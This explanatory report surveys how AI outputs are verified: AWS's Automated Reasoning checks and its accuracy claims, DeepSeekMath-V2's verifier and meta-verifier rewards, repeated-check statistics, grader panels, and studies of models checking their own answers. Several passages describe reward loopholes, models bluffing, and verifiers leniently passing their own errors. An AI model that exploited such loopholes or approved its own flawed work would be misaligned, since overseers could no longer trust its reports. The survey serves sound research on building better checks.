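AWS has advertised accuracy of up to 99% since the general release. In *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), it also promised "provable assurance" in detecting false statements by AI models. In November 2025, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of An and colleagues' paper, which reported a soundness rate above 99%. Nine days later, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural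 language test Q&A generation* (2025), and it made almost the same claim the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

AWS does not explain in these announcements how it measured accuracy. In An and colleagues' main test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Only the soundness rate reached 99%, and a checker that detected no correct responses would do even better on that measure. AWS is more careful in its technical documentation, which says that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation "may contain errors".

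### Outside tests and wider use

The consultancy tecRacer tested the service on an invented company that insures customers against vampires, zombies and aliens (*The cure?*, 2025). One rule limited cover to 50 zombies. ARc first returned "Valid" for an answer that basic insurance would not cover 51 zombies, but on a second run it flagged the translation as ambiguous. tecRacer says the inputs were the same, although the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held").

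Another of tecRacer's results suggests a fault in the extracted rules. The policy bans vampires and zombies from the same coverage area and allows at most four vampires per household. When an answer said that a customer with five vampires and ten zombies in one place was covered, ARc returned "Satisfiable". One extracted rule forbids the creatures from living together but does not mention insurance cover, so the solver may have had no way to connect the two. ARc still did not approve the answer. These few examples are not enough to estimate an error rate.

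Reports of customer use contain few measurements. AWS describes a system for managing power cuts, built with the consultancy PwC, that uses ARc's verdicts to rewrite answers. AWS credits the system with faster responses and better accuracy but gives no figures. An and colleagues mention users in education, finance and logistics but give no error rates.

In December 2026, AWS extended the approach to AI agents, models that act through software tools. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that checks each action against approved rules and, unlike ARc, blocks any action that breaks them. An agent's request to a tool usually has a fixed format, so checking it should require less interpretation than checking a chatbot's prose. But a language model still drafts the rules from company documents, and people have to catch any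 mistakes before approving the rules. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use the service.

At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". He also warned that small error rates add up (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). He estimated that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. By the same reasoning, 100 ARc decisions would have about a 45% chance of including at least one false approval at the rate in the main test.

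## A model trained to grade its own proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Amazon's checker tests an answer against a company's written rules. A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no such rules, and often no final answer to compare with a known one, so a verifier has to assess the argument itself. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model trained to write proofs and to grade them, including its own.

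In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to make a model less lenient towards its own proofs. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once it had the verifier's feedback. The usual training in mathematics does little to help because it rewards correct final answers, which a model can reach through bad reasoning, as in the case of Dana's free entry. This reward also gives the model no practice in telling a valid proof from an invalid one.

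Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to score proofs, a meta-verifier to check the verifier's criticisms, and a generator to write proofs and assess them. All three are language models that read ordinary prose, and none uses a solver or a proof checker.

### Teaching a verifier to find real flaws

The training problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0.

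Suppose the task is to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. A good proof would use the facts that *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A proof that only covers *n* = 1, 2 and 3 deserves a score of 0, even though the statement is true.

The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for coming close to the expert's score:

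R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. If the verifier gives the three-case proof a score of 0, its reward is 1, and if it gives a score of 0.5, its reward is 0.5. Shao and colleagues multiply this reward by R_format, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if not.

This reward has a loophole. The verifier could give the three-case proof a 0, justify it with the false claim that 3² + 3 is not 12, and still earn the full reward.

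To close the loophole, mathematicians scored a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train the meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then becomes:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

If all the reported flaws are imaginary, R_meta is 0 and the verifier gets no reward, even if its score is right. The new reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and Shao and colleagues do not publish how often the verifier's scores matched the experts' scores.

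In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether checking a verifier's reasons also improves its verdicts. They trained two versions of a verifier for university-level proofs. They rewarded one only for correct verdicts, and it caught 67.3% of flawed proofs. They also rewarded the other for sound reasons, and it caught 72.1% while accepting about as many valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with one written by an expert.

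DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks only the flaws that an analysis reports. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score penalizes the verifier for missing a flaw, and it can do so only if the reference score is correct.

### Rewarding the model for admitting a flaw

The generator starts as a copy of the trained verifier. It writes a proof, then an assessment of the proof in the verifier's format. Its reward combines the two:

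R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score now compares the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, and R_meta is the meta-verification score for the generator's assessment. The table shows the generator's reward if the layout is correct.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Calculation | Reward |
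|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, naming a real flaw | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, naming a real flaw | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

If the generator can produce only the three-case proof, its reward is 0.24 if it reports the gap and zero if it claims the proof is complete. Most of the reward depends on the proof itself, so the generator cannot score well by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws. The best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before answering.

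The formula can reward the generator for endorsing a proof even when it isn't very sure the proof is correct. Suppose a proof will score either 1 or 0. Endorsing it adds 0.24 if the score is 1, and naming a real flaw adds 0.24 if the score is 0, so endorsing has the higher expected reward whenever the proof is more likely than not to pass. If the generator could name the real flaw in a bad proof only half the time, endorsing would have the higher expected reward whenever the proof had more than a one-in-three chance of passing. A single self-assigned score of 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence that a proof is correct.

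The reward also assumes the verifier's score is correct. If the verifier gives full marks to a wrong proof, the generator earns a reward of 1 for giving it full marks too, but only 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0.

### Labels without human graders

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and scoring new proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring:

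1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the majority decides whether the criticism is sound.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

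This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figures.

The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Once an analysis lists *n* = 4 as a case missing from the three-case proof, the meta-verifier only has to check whether it is missing. Even if most analyses miss a flaw, a few that catch it can be enough to give the proof the right label.

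If the verifier never detects a flaw in a proof, however, the proof gets a label of 1 and enters the training data as correct. The next version of the verifier then earns no reward if it detects the flaw and gives the proof 0. Automatic labelling could therefore train a verifier to keep missing the flaws its predecessor missed. Shao and colleagues do not test whether this happened.

One way to avoid this is to get the labels from a different kind of verifier. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each proof both in ordinary language and in the formal language of the Lean proof checker. Lean then labels every step, and a second model discards failures that come only from the formal syntax. Training on about 10,600 of these proofs raised a small model's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training on PRM800K, an older dataset with human labels, raised it only to 60.3%. The quality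 of the Lean labels still depends on how well the two versions of each proof match, and a model writes both.

### What 64 clean checks are worth

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek ran a search in which the final model wrote and verified the proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each proof with eight of its analyses, mostly ones that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

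If each check independently misses a flaw with probability *p*, a flawed proof passes all 64 checks with probability *p*⁶⁴.

| Chance that one check misses the flaw | Chance that all 64 checks miss it |
|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

Repeated checks can thus turn a poor verifier into a good one, but only if it has some chance of noticing the flaw each time. If a model always treats a false theorem as true, it will miss that error in a proof even after 64 checks.

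Requiring 64 clean checks also means that even a low false-alarm rate can reject most correct proofs. If each check had an independent 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. For half of them to pass, the chance would have to be about 1%. The search therefore depends on a verifier that rarely reports nonexistent flaws, and meta-verification trains it for this.

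In practice, some flaws are harder to notice than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how this affects repeated checks. In one example, half the answers are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. If the misses were independent and equally likely for every wrong answer, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be correct. If the checks are moderately correlated, 95.3% are correct. The early checks remove the errors that are easy to spot, so most of the errors left for later checks are ones the verifier tends to miss.

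More checks can't catch flaws that the verifier never notices, which limits how accurate the accepted answers can be. If half the answers are wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones have such a flaw, at most 91% of the accepted answers will be correct. Extra checks can even lower this percentage, called precision, if they reject a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. In another of Han's examples, precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

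Kong and colleagues' verifier shows a similar effect on real proofs. A single check missed 23% of flawed proofs. When a proof had to pass all eight checks to be accepted, 15% of flawed proofs still got through. If every flawed proof had the same independent 23% chance of passing each check, fewer than one in 100,000 would have passed all eight. The share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, so the eight checks must usually have given the same verdict.

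### Which results experts checked

Mathematical experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on some tests, and the model's own verifier graded them on others. The percentages for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, come from The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
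| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | 99.0% | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 61.9% | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | Its own verifier |
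| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Proofs improved with repeated revision | Its own verifier |

The expert grades are good evidence that the system could write correct proofs. Both olympiad results reached gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its own generator, but not the other two models, to score well with this kind of verifier.

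The shortlist test has a similar problem. The generator wrote many proofs for each problem and chose the one it scored highest. The verifier rated the chosen proofs well above the average, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can reliably distinguish good proofs from flawed ones. But training had directly rewarded the generator for matching the verifier's scores, so the result may show only that their scores agree.

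The three competitions provide better evidence about the verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that where the model failed, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. They don't report how many wrong proofs passed all 64 checks, which is the number a user would most need. That number would be especially useful for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, where the system lost more than a third of the points.

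These scores have since been surpassed. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had reached 95.1% on the same advanced problems by February 2026, again graded by human experts. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with each of two agent programs. A frontier model that was not part of the run audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

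### Separating the grader from the author

DeepSeek tried to train one model to both write proofs well and grade them strictly. Aletheia uses separate components for the two jobs, built from calls to a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser corrects it, until the verifier approves or the system reaches its attempt limit.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that when the model saw its final solution without the reasoning behind it, it recognized flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong solution. Aletheia also often reports that it has failed to solve a problem. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 advanced problems and earned 98.3% of the points on those. On a set of harder, PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than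 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

Hiding the reasoning may not be enough. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system for proving open problems that first used one model to write and verify proofs in separate calls. The developers found that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so they made the verification stage more independent. The paper's account of this problem gives no error rates for either design.

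Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured the effect of adding a second grading model. They adapted DeepSeek's search method to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two specialized versions of that model. They trained one on examples of proofs and gradings, and used reinforcement learning to train the other to write proofs. Each version grades every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are perfect.

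They tested this rule on 300 proofs. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the proofs for reference, and a proof counted as correct only if it got full marks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Graders and rule | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
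| General model, 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 | 63% |
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 67% |
| Example-trained version, 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| All three, 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 63% |

The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the example-trained version had passed eight times in a row. The general model would have rejected only two of them. A second grader helped most when it was strict and made different mistakes from the first. Moshkov and colleagues did not test 16 grades from a single version, so some of the improvement may come simply from doing more checks.

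The rule rejected more than four-fifths of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while a rejected correct proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears. The same rule would be hard to defend in a system that showed users only accepted answers and never revised the rest.

Of the two wrong proofs that passed, one had a minor formal gap and received six points out of seven. The other received zero because it relied on a false claim about symmetry, and its answer had an explicit counterexample. Each of the three versions had given this second proof eight perfect grades, so it had passed 24 checks.

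At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its panel accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two problems, the system submitted its best unaccepted proofs, which earned one point each. The panel and the outside jury had both overrated these two proofs, each putting the total score at about 32. Moshkov and colleagues call this "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The jury may therefore also have missed errors in the 300-proof test, which would make the precision figures in the table too high.

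Moshkov and colleagues also dropped DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment, changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, so a system can reach gold-medal level without it. Neither paper shows how much the reward helps, because Moshkov and colleagues did not train a version with it and Shao and colleagues did not report results for a version without it.

### Graders outside the olympiads

General-purpose models are still unreliable graders of difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had checked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but also 21% of the valid ones, usually because it treated a harmless omission as a serious error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 71% of the flawed proofs, but only 56% when its reasons also had to be sound, so it sometimes identified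 the wrong flaw in a proof it was right to reject.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models, partly on expert-graded attempts at the 2025 US olympiad, and also concluded that even the best have considerable room for improvement. These results are for models without DeepSeek's kind of specialized training. Kong and colleagues tested their own verifier on the 94 proofs they had kept out of training. With its eight-check rule, it rejected 85% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 80% and accepted 63%.

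Another approach is to make the proof easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a model rewrites a proof as a series of self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A verifier checks each block separately. This method resembles VeriCoT's step-by-step method but doesn't use logical formulas. It has a similar weakness, because the model can repair or drop a flaw while rewriting the proof.

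In the largest test outside competitions, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Its verifier passed 212 solutions. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

The difference from Aletheia's 98.3% on olympiad problems is partly due to difficulty, since precision falls when correct solutions are rare. But the verifier was also not very strict. Aletheia had no correct solution for at most 637 problems, and the verifier passed a flawed one for at least 137 of them, or more than a fifth. It was still a useful filter, because it reduced the number of solutions the mathematicians had to read from 700 to 212.

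The mathematicians did not always agree on what counts as a proof. Five of them graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out. Four accepted it, one rejected it, and they still disagreed after discussing it. A verifier trained on expert scores will learn whatever standard those experts applied.

The other 63 solutions were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Some problem statements had lost a condition in copying, and one was already faulty in a paper by Erdős. A verifier that compares a proof with the problem as written would correctly accept such a solution.

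## Checking one's own answers and checking another model's

DeepSeek trained a model to grade its own proofs. Many developers instead prompt an ordinary model to check an answer, and must choose between the model that wrote the answer, a closely related model and an unrelated one. Early research on this choice gave discouraging results for self-verification.

### Early results on self-correction

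*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models trying to correct their own answers without any outside information struggled to improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. This can happen because a model told to look for mistakes may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reported similar results for formal reasoning and planning. Models that criticized their own answers often did worse than models given an ordinary prompt. Performance improved significantly when a reliable outside verifier checked the answers, even if it explained little about what was wrong.

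*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them using its own verdicts. The results depended heavily on how the model gave its verdicts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, multiple-choice verdicts produced a relative gain of 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 but a relative loss of 6.1% for the 14-billion version. One method, in which the model reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, produced a relative change between about zero and 2.5% at every model size.

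### Working out verifier gain

These papers mostly studied models checking their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checks by related and unrelated models, testing 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. To compare the results, the paper introduced verifier gain, the measure applied to VeriCoT above (precision minus the accuracy of the unfiltered answers).

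If *A* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

precision = *At* / (*At* + (1 − *A*)*f*)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones lets through 54 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. A stricter verifier that accepts only 20% of the wrong answers lets through the same 54 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. In the last row of the table, the stricter verifier checks a better model.

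| Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 27 points |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 98% | 8 points |

The stricter verifier's gain falls from 27 points to 8 when the answering model improves, because only ten wrong answers are left to remove. A verifier's gain therefore depends as much on the answering model as on the verifier itself.

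Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict how much a model improves when it keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per question, pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. But verifier gain is an upper limit on what repeated attempts could achieve, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will not improve by trying again.

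### Comparing verifiers

Lu and colleagues sorted the models into families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. Each verifier received a question and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and verification by models from other families produced the largest. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from self-verification. Models that were better at answering questions were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

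Some of the difference in gain comes from which models the verifiers were checking. A strong model that checks itself has few wrong answers to remove, as in the last row of the table. When it checks other families, many of the answers come from much weaker models, so the possible gain is larger. The share of wrong answers accepted is not limited in this way, so it is better evidence that self-verification has a problem.

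Some of the families are also related to each other. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues also count a model before and after post-training, the further training that makes it follow instructions and reason better, as two different families. If related models overlook each other's mistakes, the advantage of an unrelated verifier may be larger than these averages.

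### Why strong models accept their own mistakes

A verifier that reasons before giving its verdict may solve the problem again and compare its result with the answer it is checking. If it wrote that answer, it may repeat its original mistake, and the two will agree. An unrelated model might not make the same mistake.

This could explain why the share of wrong answers accepted rises as models improve. For example, a model might make 30 careless slips and 10 mistakes from a misunderstanding. When it checks its work, it accepts 20% of the slips and all the misunderstandings, or 16 of the 40 wrong answers (40%). If training then removes 25 of the slips, the model accepts one of the remaining five and all 10 misunderstandings. It now accepts fewer wrong answers, but they are a larger share of the total (11 of 15, or 73%).

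Lu and colleagues propose that models, like people, are also biased towards solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism based on authorship, but it would not correct a misunderstanding in the checking model's own reasoning.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as verifiers of answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was, how readily verifiers accepted each model's errors, and which dataset the questions came from, it found that all six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. General leniency therefore can't fully explain the result. Gaps in a model's knowledge may also contribute, because its own errors are the ones most likely to come from those gaps.

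In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the results of running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to mistake a failure for a pass when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, which is not clearly different from 1.

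GPT-5's ratio may be so high partly because the few mistakes in its code are subtle. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On simpler instructions, such as writing without commas, only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant preference for their own work. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias on these instructions but did not remove it.

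Other tests found little or no favouritism. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared models' grades for university-level proofs with those of human experts. After it controlled for proof quality and each grader's strictness, models hardly favoured their own families. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at detecting errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 was also worst at detecting errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

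*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science questions that reached the right answer through a shortcut. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models', which the paper describes as mild leniency. GPT-5.2 may have flagged its own solutions less often because they were better, since Claude and Gemini flagged only 21.6% of them, compared with about 26% of all solutions. GPT-5.2 still flagged its own solutions more often than Claude and Gemini flagged them.

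Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate the same work more favourably when its place in the conversation implies that they produced it.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar content. They compared 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. In both groups, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose in pairs from different families, but showed no strong trend in pairs from the same family.

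Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of how likely the verifier would have been to write the other model's text. The slope for the share of wrong answers accepted was +0.238 within families and +0.459 across them. For verifier gain, the slope was +0.043 within families and −0.183 across them. They describe these results as matching those from the first measure, but the gain within families rose slightly.

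Neither measure tests whether two models make the same mistakes, since models can write similar solutions and still make different errors. Liu (2026) looked at mistakes more directly in *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several ways of choosing one. In the "jury" method, four models from different developers, including Qwen, each solved the problem without seeing the 12 solutions, and their most common answer determined which solution was chosen.

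| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | OlympiadBench (674) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scored its own solutions | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Most common answer among the 12 | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Jury of four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

AIME and OlympiadBench test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. On all three, Qwen's scores did worse than a simple vote and the jury did better, though the jury's advantage on GPQA could be due to chance.

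The jury's advantage may partly come from models that could solve problems Qwen could not. On AIME 2024, the jury's own answers were correct 70% of the time, so a user would have done better to take those answers than to choose among Qwen's. Liu also ran comparisons in which the models were equally accurate, and concludes that a jury works because its models make different errors.

A jury fails when all its members agree on the same wrong answer. Liu calculates the chance of this as:

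*sᴹ* × E[(1 − *p*)*ᴹ*]

Here *M* is the number of models, *p* is the chance that each model solves a given problem, and *s* is the chance that a wrong answer is the popular one, meaning the one that other models also tend to give. E is the average over all problems. Suppose three models each solve 70% of problems, and half their wrong answers are the popular one. All three then give the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time if their errors are independent, and 1.9% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

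Liu never observed the whole jury agreeing on a wrong answer on AIME, but it did so on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so models that are guessing can easily pick the same wrong option.

### Reasoning training and built-in checks

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems. The training raised average accuracy in answering questions by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers, and they gained less from self-verification. Their gains from checking other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

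Lower gains from self-verification are partly to be expected, because the trained models had fewer wrong answers left to remove. Lu and colleagues also suggest that these models already check their work while they write, which would leave few mistakes they can recognize for a separate check to find. They searched the models' answers for expressions such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

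This is compatible with a high rate of false approvals, since the mistakes left for the second check would be the ones the model tends to miss. But the evidence for it is weak. A single "wait" counts as a check, whether or not the model then reconsiders anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that most such checks have little effect on the final answer, in which case they would leave plenty of mistakes for a separate check to find. The comparison also covers only four families, which differ in many other ways.

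### Tasks that are easier to check

Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains in logic puzzles and mathematics. One of their tasks is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. This can take many attempts, but it is easy to check a proposed solution by putting its values into the conditions. Checking a finished sudoku for repeated numbers is similarly easy.

Multiplying two grids of numbers offers no such shortcut, because the obvious check is to do the multiplication again. Answers to factual questions are also hard to check without outside help. If a model's training did not give it a fact, such as which river runs through a city, rereading its answer will not supply it, so gains on knowledge questions were smaller.

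A model may not use a shortcut for checking an answer even where one exists. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including programming and multi-step problems. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-verification usefully indicated whether to trust an answer in some settings but was unstable in others. The paper suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky and still fail to notice that a fluent answer is false.

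### Training a model to check its answers

Models may be poor at checking their own answers partly because they have had little training in it. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. A program determined whether each solution was right by comparing it with a known answer, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for honest self-assessment relied on another model's score.

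The table shows how often the models correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to check answers made them better at checking and about as good at solving problems as copies trained to solve them. Training them to solve problems did not reliably improve their checking. Averaged over six tests, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems after learning to check and 38.9% after learning to solve. The version trained to check also wrote only about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with a better sense of when it is wrong can skip unnecessary checks.

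This weakens the idea that a model's ability to check itself is fixed by its ability to solve problems. But the largest model scored only 0.7 points higher at checking when trained to check than when trained to solve. Chen and colleagues also left out problems on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, because these offered little useful feedback. As a result, the model got no practice on the problems where its misunderstandings are probably hardest to correct.

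### Asking a different question

A model can also check itself more effectively if the check does more than repeat its original work. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often write proofs containing invalid steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of check for mathematics problems. A backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets the conditions in the problem. A forward check goes through the reasoning in order and tests whether the answer is complete. Suppose the problem is to find all numbers whose square is 9, and the model answers "3". The backward check passes, because 3² = 9, but a forward check should show that −3 is missing.

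An answer has to pass both checks. If it fails one and the model changes it, the new answer has to pass both. The model can use Z3 and other mathematical software for exact calculations, but it decides what to calculate and whether the answer passes.

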